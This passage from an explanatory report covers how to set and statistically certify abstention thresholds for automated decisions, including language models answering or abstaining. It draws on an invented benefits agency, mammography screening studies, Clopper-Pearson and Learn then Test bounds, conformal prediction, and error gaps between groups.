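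Franc and colleagues proved that the best rule under either limit has the same form as the cost rule. The system should accept every case whose expected loss is below a threshold and hold every case above it. For cases at the threshold, it may have to accept some at random to meet the limit exactly. Organisations with different aims can therefore use the same kind of control, but they need to set different thresholds. Like Chow's result, the proof assumes that the true risk of each case is known.

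The three approaches can still lead to different decisions on the same case. Suppose the invented agency sets an error limit of 3%. The 8,000 safer claims have an error rate of 2%, so the agency could also accept about 420 of the riskier claims, chosen at random, and stay within the limit. Each of those acceptances has a 22% chance of being wrong, and under the cost rule the agency would hold all of these claims. An average limit should therefore come with a maximum risk for any single decision.

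If review capacity is fixed, the threshold depends on the caseload. If the hypothetical agency can review 2,000 claims a month and the number of claims doubles to 20,000, it must accept 2,000 riskier claims that the old threshold would have held. Selective risk rises from 2% to 4.2%, although neither the system nor the mix of claims has changed.

Another common standard is to be no worse than present practice. If officials decided all 10,000 claims in the invented example with a 5% error rate, they would get 500 wrong. With the control, the total is 260 errors, 160 by the system and 100 by officials. The agency could let the system decide about 1,400 of the 2,000 riskier claims and still make no more errors than before. The standard is easy to explain, but it lets an organisation give up most of the available improvement.

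Any threshold *t* also implies a cost of error, which follows from turning the cost rule round:

C = v / (t − e)

With the invented review cost and reviewer error rate, an agency that chooses a threshold of 0.25 is acting as if an error cost 200, and one that chooses 0.07 is acting as if it cost 2,000. Calculating this implied cost is a useful check on a threshold chosen for other reasons.

### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

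In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) used an AI model called Mirai to score 114,229 past screening mammograms from one institution, 864 of which were followed by a cancer diagnosis within a year. They then calculated what would have happened if radiologists had read only the exams that scored above a cut-off and the system had reported the rest as normal.

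| | Cut-off 0.20 | Cut-off 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Readings spared | 85,220 (75%) | 41,127 (36%) |
| Cancers ruled out | 223 | 49 |
| Of these, cancers that radiologists had caught | 141 | 30 |
| Cancers in the remaining exams that radiologists had missed | 66 | 129 |
| Extra cancers found, if radiologists now catch 30% of those | 20 | 39 |
| Net change in missed cancers | 121 more | 9 fewer |

The researchers found the cut-off of 0.20 with Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. They call the result mathematically optimal, but it depends on how the index weighs missed cancers against needless readings. Missing one cancer lowers sensitivity by 1/864, and reading one healthy exam lowers specificity by 1/113,365. The index therefore treats one missed cancer as equal to 131 needless readings, only because there were 131 healthy exams for every cancer.

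In the table, raising the cut-off from 0.05 to 0.20 spares another 44,093 readings but misses another 111 cancers that radiologists had caught, or one cancer for about every 400 readings spared. Up to 0.05, one cancer is missed for about every 1,400 readings spared. The scores themselves can't be used in the cost rule because they aren't calibrated to the chance of cancer in these women. Of the 1,430 exams that scored between 0.19 and 0.20, only 8 (0.6%) showed cancer.

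Bernstein and colleagues report that the cut-off of 0.05 would lead to no additional missed cancers if detection improves by the assumed 30% among the exams that radiologists still read. Radiologists might find more cancers in these exams because they have fewer to read, because a larger share contain cancer, or because they know that the AI did not clear them. But no radiologist worked under these conditions in the study, and the researchers call the 30% hypothetical and the true rate unknown.

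The gain would have to be at least 23% to make up for the 30 missed cancers. With a gain of 10%, radiologists would find 13 more cancers, leaving 17 additional misses. A programme that expected a 10% gain would need a cut-off of 0.03 to avoid a net loss, and would spare 21% of readings. At a cut-off of 0.20, the programme would miss 75 additional cancers even if radiologists found all 66 cancers they had overlooked.

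A 30% gain also seems optimistic at the stricter cut-off. Radiologists would still read 64% of the exams, and the cancer rate among those exams would be only 11 per 1,000, against 7.6 per 1,000 in all exams. The researchers suggest that a programme first measure the gain by having radiologists read the same exams with and without the AI at different cut-offs.

The estimates also leave out exams without a full year of follow-up and do not count any additional false alarms among the exams that radiologists still read. However, the cut-off of 0.05 would have spared 2,444 women without cancer from a recall for further tests.

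### How screening studies chose their cut-offs

Researchers rarely choose a threshold by weighing the consequences of errors. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviewed 13 studies with about a million exams in total and recorded how each set its threshold.

| How the study chose its cut-off | Studies |
|---|---|
| Fixed it in advance, usually on separate data | 4 |
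| Used the supplier's preset | 3 |
| Chose it to meet a target | 2 |
| Tuned it on the study's own validation data | 1 |
| Tuned it on the test data | 1 |
| Used no cut-off and only displayed the AI's results | 2 |

The review doesn't describe any study as explicitly comparing the harm of a missed cancer with the cost of a reading. The two target-driven studies used the kinds of limit described above. A Swedish group chose the score that would exclude about half of all exams, and its simulated programme found 121 cancers instead of 127. An American group chose the lowest score that would keep every cancer radiologists had found in the validation data. On new exams, its rule avoided 19% of readings and found 172 of the 173 cancers.

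A supplier's preset threshold is convenient, and it stops the buyer from tuning it on the test data. But the cost rule needs the local cost of a review and the local reviewers' error rate, and the supplier usually knows neither. The same threshold can also work differently in different places, as hospitals found with Epic's sepsis score.

One of the studies used a preset cut-off in British and Hungarian screening, with AI replacing the second radiologist. The number of initial readings fell by half, but the number of exams that needed an additional reader to settle a disagreement rose by 270%. In an Australian study of the same design, that number rose by 305% at one cut-off and by 113% at another with higher specificity. The choice of cut-off therefore had a large effect on how much work the AI saved.

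Sossavi and colleagues found that programmes using AI to sort exams detected about as many cancers as standard reading, with a pooled ratio of 1.02. They point out that the researchers in these studies had set the thresholds to preserve sensitivity. That choice partly explains the close agreement, so another programme could not expect the same result from copying a threshold.

### Two thresholds

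A system that can give two answers may need two thresholds. Suppose the invented claims model estimates the probability *p* that a claimant is ineligible, so that a payment is wrong with probability *p* and a denial with probability 1 − *p*. With the thresholds of 0.20 for payments and 0.09 for denials, the system may, on its own, pay a claim when *p* is at most 0.20 and deny it when *p* is at least 0.91. An official decides every claim in between. The band for automatic denials is narrower because a wrongful denial is worse than a wrongful payment.

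A Danish study in the review by Sossavi and colleagues simulated this design on 114,421 mammograms. The system reported exams with a score below 5 as normal and recalled women with a score above 9.989, on a scale that ends at 10. Two radiologists read the rest. First readings fell by 63% and recalls fell from 2,898 to 2,357, but cancers found also fell, from 791 to 779.

Each threshold should have its own error penalty, because further tests usually correct a wrong recall, while a wrong "normal" result can go unnoticed until the next screening.

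### Penalties for wrong answers

The cost rule also applies to language models that can answer or say "I don't know". To discourage the guessing that accuracy scores reward, Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed telling the model in each question to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t* / (1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering has an expected score of

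p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 1 point at *t* = 0.5 and 9 points at *t* = 0.9. (At *t* = 0.75 the formula gives 3, although the paper prints 2.) The invented agency's threshold of 0.15 corresponds to *t* = 0.85 and a penalty of 5.7. This is also the ratio between the 340 it loses by accepting a wrong decision and the 60 it saves by accepting a right one.

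A stated penalty only works if the model responds to it. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 small open models on 500 factual questions, using an equivalent scoring rule. The models reacted to the wording of the prompt and hardly at all to the penalty. At *t* = 0.75, telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate, which should have risen, by less than one percentage point.

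Larger models do somewhat better. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested the proposal on four leading models. According to Moon, all four abstained more often as *t* rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 each would have scored higher by never answering. Moon also reports that in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), abstention rates barely changed with the stated penalty. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a prompt written for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma 3 27B. Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the stated threshold reached 80%, though other wordings worked better.

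An operator should therefore apply the threshold outside the model, where a higher *t* can never lead to more answers. Moon did this by asking each model whether its answer was correct and recalibrating the resulting score on questions with known answers. At *t* = 0.5, the models answered 46% of the questions and were right on 71% of those. With the instruction to abstain, they answered only 7%. But when Moon calibrated the score on one set of questions and used it on another, the score sometimes did worse than the instruction.

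Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, using a second model trained to select answers. On questions like those used in training, the second model raised coverage from 20% to 31% and lowered selective risk from 23% to 14.5%, compared with a simpler calibrated score. On a different set of questions, withholding every answer would have scored better. Both results show that a threshold based on the right costs can still fail if the calibration data does not match the questions in use.

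### Risk across many steps

The rules so far apply to a single decision, but many AI systems complete a task in a series of steps. A limit on the risk of each step does not limit the risk of the task to the same figure. If each of *n* steps has a chance *r* of error and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If a task has 50 steps, each with a 1% chance of error, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 39%. To keep that chance at 1%, the limit for each step would have to be about 0.02%. If the errors are not independent, the chance of at least one error in 50 steps at 1% each could be anywhere from 1%, when all the errors occur together, to 50%, when no two ever occur in the same task.

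The same calculation applies to repeated decisions about one person. If the invented system recalculated a claimant's payment every month with a 2% chance of error each time, she would have a 22% chance of at least one wrong payment in a year, assuming that errors in different months are independent.

A very strict limit on every step would interrupt the task too often. Even if the system stopped at only 2% of steps, it would interrupt a 50-step task once on average. Instead, the whole task can have a risk budget, such as 5%, and the system can add up the step risks as it works. It passes the task to a person before the total exceeds the budget. If the step risks are calibrated, the chance of an error in the steps the system took alone is at most 5%, whether or not the errors are independent.

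Later steps correct some errors before they do damage, but other errors can't be undone. The estimated harm of an error should therefore include everything that follows from it. In the hypothetical agency, misreading a payslip matters little if a later check against tax records would reveal the mistake. Sending the payment is the last point at which an official can prevent the harm, so a stricter threshold makes sense there.

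### Who should set the costs

A threshold based on costs can be unfair if the people who set the costs leave out harm to others. Most of the harm of a wrongful denial falls on the claimant, so an agency that counts only its own spending will set the error cost too low. If the agency refuses uncertain claims instead of reviewing them, holding a claim costs it almost nothing, and the cost rule would justify refusing almost every claim. This calculation leaves out the harm to claimants who have to apply again or give up.

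Money spent is also a poor measure of harm. Pamova and colleagues list Russian costs of up to 4,886 rubles (about $60) for a false alarm in breast screening, 553,038 rubles for treating a stage 3 cancer and 545,303 rubles for stage 4. By treatment cost alone, it would be slightly better to find a cancer at stage 4 than at stage 3, although a patient at stage 4 is much more likely to die. Pamova and colleagues acknowledge that the figures leave out what a death means for the family.

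Bernstein and colleagues see choosing a threshold as a policy decision that should consider patients' preferences, staffing, the law and the institution's tolerance for risk. The developers' role is to show how many errors of each kind and how many reviews each threshold would produce. In the benefits agency, the choice should therefore involve claimants' representatives, the officials who will do the reviews, and a manager who answers publicly for the decisions.

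Some people object to assigning a numerical value to harms such as a missed cancer or the loss of a home. Bernstein and colleagues avoid doing so because such values are hard to justify, including ethically. The usual reply is that every threshold implies such a value anyway. The threshold in the mammogram study, for example, spared roughly 400 readings for each cancer missed.

That reply is correct, but describing the trade-off a threshold implies does not justify choosing it. Adding up harms and benefits also allows many small benefits to outweigh a disaster for one person. Even "no additional missed cancers" involves a trade between people. At the cut-off of 0.05, 30 women would lose a diagnosis they had received, while 39 different women might gain one.

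People who disagree about costs may still agree on a threshold. In the invented month, the scores are either 0.02 or 0.22, so the agency would hold the same 2,000 claims for any error cost above about 235. Real scores are more spread out, but the agency can still count the claims that one side would hold and the other would accept. If there are few, it can hold them all.

An organisation can also exclude some decisions from the calculation, for example by requiring an official to decide every denial. This prevents harm to claimants from being traded against savings, but it may not reduce errors. In the invented month, the system issued 1,000 denials on its own and got 30 wrong, while officials with a 5% error rate would have got 50 wrong. In that case, the agency should justify the requirement on the grounds that people are entitled to a human decision on something so serious, rather than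 present it as a way to prevent mistakes.

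## Showing that errors stay within the limit

The invented benefits agency has set its threshold at 0.15 and wants to promise that at most 3% of the decisions the system makes alone are wrong. It tests this on 2,000 previously unused claims with known correct answers. The system decides 1,600 of them alone and gets 32 wrong, an error rate of 2%.

This result does not prove that the selective risk is at most 2%, because another 2,000 claims would have contained a different number of errors. If the true selective risk were 2.4%, about one sample in six would show 32 errors or fewer. An agency that passed every control whose observed error rate was within the limit would pass about half of the controls whose true error rate was slightly over it. To support its promise, the agency needs an upper bound on the selective risk that allows for the possibility that the sample contained unusually few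 errors.

### The exact upper bound

The standard bound for a count of errors is the one that the statisticians Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. It is the highest error rate at which so few errors would still have a 5% chance of occurring. With *k* errors among *n* accepted decisions, the upper bound *U* solves

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) Uⁱ (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ

The left side is the chance of finding *k* or fewer errors if the true rate were *U*. The right side, δ, is how much chance of being misled the agency will accept, here 0.05 for 95% confidence. A spreadsheet can compute *U* from the beta distribution with parameters *k* + 1 and *n* − *k*. For the invented test, BETA.INV(0.95, 33, 1568) gives about 2.7%.

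The control therefore passes a 3% limit and fails a 2.5% limit. It fails because the sample is too small to rule out a true rate above 2.5%, which does not show that the true rate is that high. The table shows how the bound falls as the sample grows if the observed rate stays at 2%.

| Accepted test decisions (invented) | Errors | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 6.2% |
| 400 | 8 | 3.6% |
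| 1,600 | 32 | 2.7% |
| 8,000 | 160 | 2.3% |

Before collecting the data, the agency should work out how likely a good control is to pass. With 1,600 accepted decisions, a 3% limit allows up to 36 errors. A control with a true selective risk of 2% would pass about four times in five and otherwise fail by chance.

The test needs the fewest decisions when it finds no errors. The formula then reduces to *U* = 1 − δ^(1/n), and at 95% confidence the agency needs 299 accepted decisions for a 1% limit or 2,995 for a 0.1% limit. At 80% coverage, it would need to check about 374 claims to get 299 accepted decisions. One error raises the requirement for the 1% limit from 299 to 473 accepted decisions, and five errors raise it to 1,049.

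A test that allows no errors needs the smallest sample, but controls well within the limit often fail it. A control with a true selective risk of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, would pass a test of 299 decisions only 22% of the time. Even at 0.1%, it would fail about one test in four. An organisation that expects to find some errors should plan for a larger sample.

The exact bound applies when every error counts the same. If the agency weights errors by harm, it needs a bound that works for any loss between 0 and 1, such as Hoeffding's. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, offer a choice between the two bounds for simple errors. Hoeffding's is

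U = k/n + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

This bound gives 5.1% for 32 errors in 1,600 cases, nearly twice the exact bound, because it doesn't account for rare errors varying less from sample to sample. Dong and Shinnou generally prefer the exact bound when the system accepts few cases.

The exact bound also requires every accepted decision to have had the same chance of entering the sample. In the earlier invented example, the agency deliberately departed from this by checking half of the denials and a tenth of the payments. It can instead compute a 97.5% bound for each kind of decision and average the two, weighting each by its share of the caseload. With 15 errors in 500 denials and 13 in 700 payments, the bounds are 4.9% and 3.2%, and the combined 95% bound is about 3.4%.

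### Trying 20 thresholds on the same data

The agency chose its threshold of 0.15 by comparing costs before it looked at the test data, so it had only one threshold to test. Many organisations instead try a range of thresholds on the same cases and keep the one that accepts the most cases while staying within the limit. Each test has up to a 5% chance of passing a threshold whose errors exceed the limit. If 20 thresholds were all slightly over the limit and their tests were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be about 64%.

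The tests overlap because a claim accepted at 0.10 is also accepted at 0.15, so the true chance is lower by an unknown amount. The Bonferroni correction works however much the tests overlap. It divides δ by the number of thresholds, so with 20 thresholds the agency tests each one at 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025, or 99.75% confidence.

The invented threshold of 0.15 then has an upper bound of about 3.2% instead of 2.7%, so it no longer meets the 3% limit, even though the system and its 32 errors are the same. The correction also makes it harder for a good control to pass, because it lowers the number of allowed errors from 36 to 29. A control with a true selective risk of 2% would pass only about one time in three. To certify a 3% limit after trying 20 thresholds, the agency would need about 2,200 accepted test decisions with the same 2% error rate.

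The agency can avoid this drawback by choosing the threshold on separate tuning data, then testing only that threshold on the test data. If it wants to choose the threshold on the test data, it can use one of the procedures below, which allocate the permitted chance of error more carefully.

### Selection with Guaranteed Risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, reduced the number of thresholds to test by using a binary search. Their procedure, Selection with Guaranteed Risk, works on *m* validation cases with known answers:

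1. Sort the cases by the model's confidence.
2. Set the threshold at the middle case, and count the accepted cases and the errors among them.
3. Compute the upper bound with δ divided by the number of steps in the search, which is log₂ *m* rounded up.
4. If the bound is below the limit, move to a looser threshold, halfway through the remaining cases. If not, move to a stricter one in the same way.
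5. Repeat until the steps run out, then report the last threshold together with its bound.

With the invented agency's 2,000 claims, the search takes 11 steps. If it reached the threshold of 0.15, the bound there would be 3.1%, slightly lower than the 3.2% for a list of 20 but still above the 3% limit. The bound at the last threshold the search tries may also exceed the limit, so the operator has to compare the reported bound with the limit before using that threshold.

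Geifman and El-Yaniv tested their method on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They guaranteed, with 99.9% probability, an error rate of at most 2% while the model still answered almost 60% of the cases. An answer counted as right if the correct label was among the model's five best guesses.

In this search, the errors found at one threshold determine which threshold is tested next. Later methods usually fix the full list of candidate thresholds before anyone looks at the test answers, which makes the correction easier to justify.

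### Learn then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Learn then Test*, treat every candidate threshold as a hypothesis to reject. The hypothesis is that the threshold's risk is above the limit, and the data has to provide strong evidence against it. For a simple count of errors, the procedure is:

1. List the candidate thresholds without using the test data.
2. For each one, compute the chance of seeing so few errors if the selective risk were exactly at the limit. This is the p-value.
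3. Apply a rule that keeps the chance of passing even one bad threshold at or below δ.
4. Choose any threshold from those that pass, usually the one that accepts the most cases.

For the invented threshold of 0.15 and a limit of 3%, the p-value is about 0.9%. The threshold passes at the 5% level if it is the only one tested, but fails under a Bonferroni correction for 20 thresholds, which lowers the cutoff to 0.25%.

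Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend a different rule, fixed-sequence testing, when the user knows in advance which thresholds are most likely to be safe. The user tests the thresholds in order, from most to least likely to be safe, each at the full 5% level, and stops at the first failure. The stopping rule removes the need to correct for multiple tests. To pass any bad threshold, the procedure must pass the earliest bad one in the sequence, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

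The table shows the results of both rules on the invented test data, from the strictest threshold to the loosest. It includes only four of the 20 candidate thresholds, and the fixed sequence contains only these four.

| Invented threshold | Accepted | Wrong | Bound in a fixed sequence | Bound corrected for 20 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1,400 | 12 | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| 0.10 | 1,500 | 20 | 1.9% | 2.4% |
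| 0.15 | 1,600 | 32 | 2.7% | 3.2% |
| 0.20 | 1,700 | 49 | 3.6% | 4.2% |

With fixed-sequence testing, the thresholds 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 pass, and testing stops when 0.20 fails. The agency can therefore use 0.15 and keep 80% of claims automated. With the Bonferroni correction, the loosest threshold in the table that passes is 0.10, which lowers coverage to 75%.

The agency must set the order of the thresholds without using the test data. If it chose to start at 0.15 after seeing the results, it would lose the guarantee. It should also avoid starting with a threshold that accepts very few cases. If the first threshold accepted only 60 test claims, the bound would be 4.9% even with no errors, which is too high to pass. Testing would stop there without certifying any threshold, although looser ones later in the list would have passed. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a variant that reduces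 this problem by starting at several places in the list and dividing δ among them.

With probability at least 1 − δ, all the thresholds that pass have risks within the limit simultaneously. The operator can therefore choose among them for any reason, including their results on the same data.

The framework can also test several limits together. *Risk Control for LLM as a Judge with Abstention*, a worked example from the software library MAPIE, applies it to two thresholds for a language model that judges whether answers are hallucinated (made up). A score at or below the lower threshold means "not hallucinated", a score at or above the upper one means "hallucinated", and the judge abstains in between. The example uses simulated scores and requires at least 85% of "not hallucinated" verdicts and 80% of "hallucinated" verdicts to be correct, with abstention on at most 20% of cases, all at 90%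 confidence.

The procedure chose thresholds of 0.40 and 0.50. On the test data, the judge abstained on 7.7% of cases, and 92.3% of its "not hallucinated" verdicts and 88.0% of its "hallucinated" verdicts were correct. A naive search that only compared observed rates with the targets chose 0.40 for both thresholds, so the judge never abstained. With these thresholds, 81.6% of its "hallucinated" verdicts on the test data were correct, which also met the target. The safety margin from the extra abstentions was therefore unnecessary in this run, but the naive search provided no way to establish that in advance.

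### Language models, and what to do when no threshold passes

Dong and Shinnou apply the same reasoning to a language model that answers questions. The operator runs the model on held-out questions, marks each answer right or wrong, and records its uncertainty score. For each of *K* thresholds fixed in advance, the operator computes the upper bound at δ / *K*, then selects the loosest threshold whose bound is within the limit. The score can come from any method, because the guarantee still holds with a poor score, although the system can then answer fewer questions.

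Anyone implementing the method should follow the paper's theorem instead of its pseudocode. The pseudocode omits the division by *K* and tries every score in the calibration data as a threshold, so it would test hundreds or thousands of thresholds with a bound that is valid for only one.

If no threshold passes, the procedure returns none, and the system has to abstain on every case. This is a valid result, and it can mean that the model is not accurate enough, that the score does not separate right answers from wrong ones, or that there is too little data. With a 3% limit and 95% confidence, for example, a threshold that accepts fewer than 99 test cases cannot pass, even if the system gets all of them right.

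An operator who relaxes the limit until something passes is choosing the limit from the test data, so the stated confidence no longer holds. Testing again on a fresh sample is better, but repeated attempts also need a correction. A control whose true error rate is slightly over the limit has about a 5% chance of passing each test and about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. The agency should decide in advance how many attempts it will allow and divide δ among them.

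### What conformal prediction guarantees

Suppliers sometimes support a claim about errors with conformal prediction, a method that gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one. To build 95% sets, the developer takes a calibration sample of *n* cases with known answers and scores how badly the model's output fits the right answer in each. The developer then sorts the scores from best fit to worst and uses the one in position 0.95 × (*n* + 1), rounded up, as the cut-off. For a new case, the set contains every answer that fits at least as well as the cut-off. Averaged over calibration samples and new cases, the set contains the right answer at least 95% of the time.

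Researchers also call this "coverage", but it is not the share of cases that the system decides alone. The early-stopping rule of Xie and colleagues uses the same kind of cut-off and limits false stops to 5% of answerable questions.

The guarantee limits the error rate across all cases, but the rate can be much higher among the cases the system decides alone. Suppose the invented claims system decides a claim when its 95% set contains a single answer and holds the claim otherwise. Of 10,000 claims, 8,000 get a single answer and 2,000 get a set with all three possible answers (pay in full, pay in part, deny). The method can be wrong on 500 claims and still meet its guarantee. Because the three-answer sets always contain the right answer, all 500 errors would be among the 8,000 decided claims, for a selective risk of 6.25%. If only 1,000 claims got a single answer, half of the system's decisions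 could be wrong.

Under this rule, conformal prediction limits only the silent error rate. To get a limit on selective risk, the agency has to divide that limit by coverage, which gives 5% / 80% = 6.25%. Conformal risk control, an extension of the method, limits average loss instead of the miss rate, but its usual form also averages over all cases. Some newer conformal methods target errors among selected cases, so a buyer should ask which error rate the guarantee covers.

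### Two additions from 2026

A very strict threshold can meet any error limit by accepting almost nothing. Yu and Liu's June 2026 method addresses this with a single certificate that selective risk stays below a limit, coverage stays above a minimum, and the value of the accepted decisions, minus the penalty for abstaining, is at least a stated amount. The method also works for losses between 0 and 1, such as the share of an image that a model mislabels.

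The additional assurance requires more data. Besides keeping three separate data sets, the user needs at least

32 · ln(32m / δ) / π

cases to certify, where *m* is the number of threshold settings and π is the minimum coverage. For 20 settings, 95% confidence and a minimum coverage of 50%, that is 606 cases. This is only the number at which the mathematics begins to apply. If the invented agency kept its 80% coverage and 2% error rate, the method would need just over 10,000 test claims to certify a 3% limit. The exact bound with a correction for 20 thresholds needs about 2,750, although it certifies only the error rate.

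Yu and Liu tested the method on models that label every part of a photograph. On the COCO collection, with 4,000 images for certification and a 10% limit on the average loss, it certified a setting that accepted about 22% of images. A simpler method based on Hoeffding's bound could not certify any setting. On another collection, ADE20K, the simpler method certified 4 to 11 percentage points more coverage. That test had 1,500 images, fewer than the 2,712 that the new method requires. An organisation that only needs to limit the number of errors would gain little from the more complex method.

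Wang, Ye and colleagues found a fault in a published method that some of them had helped to develop (*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, November 2026). The earlier method tries every observed score as a threshold and selects the loosest one that appears to meet the limit. Wang and colleagues constructed a case where the model's answers are right for the lowest tenth of risk scores, wrong for the next tenth, right for the next four tenths and wrong for the rest. With 25 calibration cases and a limit of 20%, the method has an error rate of 20.8%. This figure is exact, so simulation noise can't explain the excess. The excess is small, but a method presented as guaranteeing a limit should not exceed it.

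The fault arises because selective risk can rise, fall and rise again as the threshold loosens. A search for the loosest threshold that seems acceptable will sometimes stop at one where the sample happened to contain few errors. The corrected method first certifies a stricter threshold on one data set. It then uses a second set to loosen that threshold by no more than a number of cases calculated from the safety margin at the stricter threshold.

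The corrected guarantee is weaker than that of Learn then Test. It limits the error rate averaged over all the calibration samples the operator might have drawn, so the error rate at the threshold the operator installs may exceed the limit. The corrected method also tends to accept fewer cases. Across 60 comparisons on question-answering tasks, Learn then Test kept more answers in 51, the same number in 3 and fewer in 6. On one set of multiple-choice questions with a 20% limit, it answered 99.9% of questions and got 16% of those wrong, while the corrected method answered 77.5% and got 7.8% of those wrong. The model was already within the limit without abstaining, but only Learn then Test had enough statistical power to show it. Most controls on serious decisions are fixed systems, for which Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Learn then Test may be preferable.

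### What a certificate means

For the invented control, the complete statement would be: "When this version of the system uses a threshold of 0.15 on claims like those in the test sample, on average at most 3% of the decisions it issues alone are wrong. Our test method has at most a 5% chance of approving a control whose error rate is over the limit."

The guarantee's most important condition is that the cases in use come from the same source as the test cases, and later checks have to show whether they still do. In *Trading via Selective Classification*, Chalkidis and Savani (2021) used Selection with Guaranteed Risk at 99.9% confidence to decide when to trade metal futures. They validated each model on two months of prices and tested it on the following six. The guarantee could extend to those six months only if prices continued to behave as before, whatever the stated confidence.

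The test errors must also be independent. If one employer's misread payslips caused ten of the 32 errors in the invented example, the sample contains less information than 1,600 independent claims would, and the upper bound is too low. The known answers must be correct too. If the officials who checked the claims missed a quarter of the errors, the true count would be about 43 and the upper bound about 3.5%, which is above the limit.

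Even when all these conditions hold, the certificate does not support the following conclusions:

- No claimant has more than a 3% chance of a wrong decision. The limit is an average over accepted claims. If the scores are calibrated, a claimant with a score of 0.14 has a 14% chance of a wrong decision.
- The error rate will be below 3% every month. A small office that accepts 200 claims a month, with a true selective risk of 2%, would see an error rate above 3% in about one month in nine.
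- The limit holds for every group of claimants. A group with few claims can have a much higher error rate without moving the average, so it needs a limit and a test of its own.
- The errors are minor. The certificate counts a wrongful denial and a small overpayment equally, unless the agency built severity into the loss.
- The whole process makes few mistakes. The test covers accepted decisions only, and the officials who decide the held claims may do better or worse.
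- There is a 95% chance that a control which passed is within the limit. The 5% describes how often the test would approve a bad control, and the share of bad controls among those that pass also depends on how many bad ones people submit. Suppose 100 suppliers each offer the agency a control slightly over the limit. About five will pass by luck, and every certified control will be a bad one.

Wang and colleagues give an extreme example of the last mistake. A system is wrong 40% of the time, the limit is 20%, and the test has 20 cases. The system passes only if all 20 answers are right, which happens about once in 27,000 tests. The test almost always rejects this system, but if the system does pass, its true error rate is still 40%. A buyer should ask a supplier how many systems, thresholds and test samples it tried before obtaining the certificate.

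## Checking the threshold for different groups of people

An agency can prove that its control stays within the error limit overall even if it barely works for one group of people. In the invented claims system, suppose 1,000 of the month's 10,000 claimants were born abroad. Official records often spell their names in several ways, so the model sometimes attaches another person's earnings to one of their claims. The wrong record looks complete, so the risk score stays low.

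| Invented figures | Born abroad | Everyone else | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong if the system decides everything | 108 (10.8%) | 492 (5.5%) | 600 (6%) |
| Accepted decisions | 800 | 7,200 | 8,000 |
| Wrong accepted decisions | 64 (8%) | 96 (1.3%) | 160 (2%) |
| Errors caught | 44 of 108 (41%) | 396 of 492 (80%) | 440 of 600 (73%) |

Claimants born abroad are twice as likely as others to get a wrong decision without the threshold, and six times as likely among accepted decisions. The overall figures don't show this increase, because selective risk is still 2% and the abstention rate is 20% for both groups. The score is calibrated for the caseload as a whole, but for claimants born abroad a score of 0.02 means an 8% chance of error.

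To find such a gap, the agency has to know which validation cases belong to the group and check enough of them. A random sample of 1,600 accepted claims would include only about 160 from claimants born abroad. Each group needs its own confidence bound, so the agency should over-sample small groups.

### Why abstaining can widen a gap

The same thing happens with real data. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained standard models on five public data sets and raised the confidence needed for an answer. Average accuracy improved on all five, but accuracy for the group where it was lowest improved much less than for the others, or fell.

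All five data sets contain a shortcut that works for most cases. In one, the model looks for fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors commonly treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead. It then fails on patients who have the fluid but no tube, whose condition may still be undiagnosed. The model makes many of these errors with high confidence, so they pass the threshold.

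Jones and colleagues describe this with a "margin" *M*, which is the model's confidence when it is right and minus its confidence when it is wrong. A confidence threshold τ removes the cases with margins between −τ and τ, which leaves an accuracy of

P(M ≥ τ) / [P(M ≥ τ) + P(M ≤ −τ)]

Suppose margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. In a group with an average margin of 1, the model is right 84% of the time, and a threshold of 1 raises that to 96%. In a group with an average of −0.5, it is right 31% of the time, and the same threshold lowers that to 18%, because it removes low-confidence cases and the confident ones that remain are mostly wrong. Jones and colleagues proved that for symmetric curves of this general kind, accuracy rises steadily with more abstention in a group that starts above 50% and falls steadily in one that starts below.

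The harmful case occurred in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which the model had to recognise hair colour. On three other data sets, including the X-rays, accuracy in the worst group rose at some thresholds and fell at others. On the fifth data set, the model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When it answered only half the cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst.

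To test whether some widening was unavoidable, Jones and colleagues compared each control with a random redistribution, which kept the number of right and wrong answers at each threshold but spread them over the groups without regard to confidence. The real controls did substantially worse for the worst group than this redistribution. For a control to match it, a group with twice the error rate of the others would need at least twice as large a share of its cases at the point where the model is completely undecided. Groups on which the model makes confident errors rarely meet that condition.

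The remedy they tested was to train the model, before applying any threshold, to minimise the loss in whichever group was doing worst. This made accuracy much more equal across groups. Abstaining then improved accuracy at a similar rate in every group, although small gaps remained on two data sets. The method requires a group label for every training case. The study measured only accuracy, so it did not account for the burden on a group whose cases the system holds more often.

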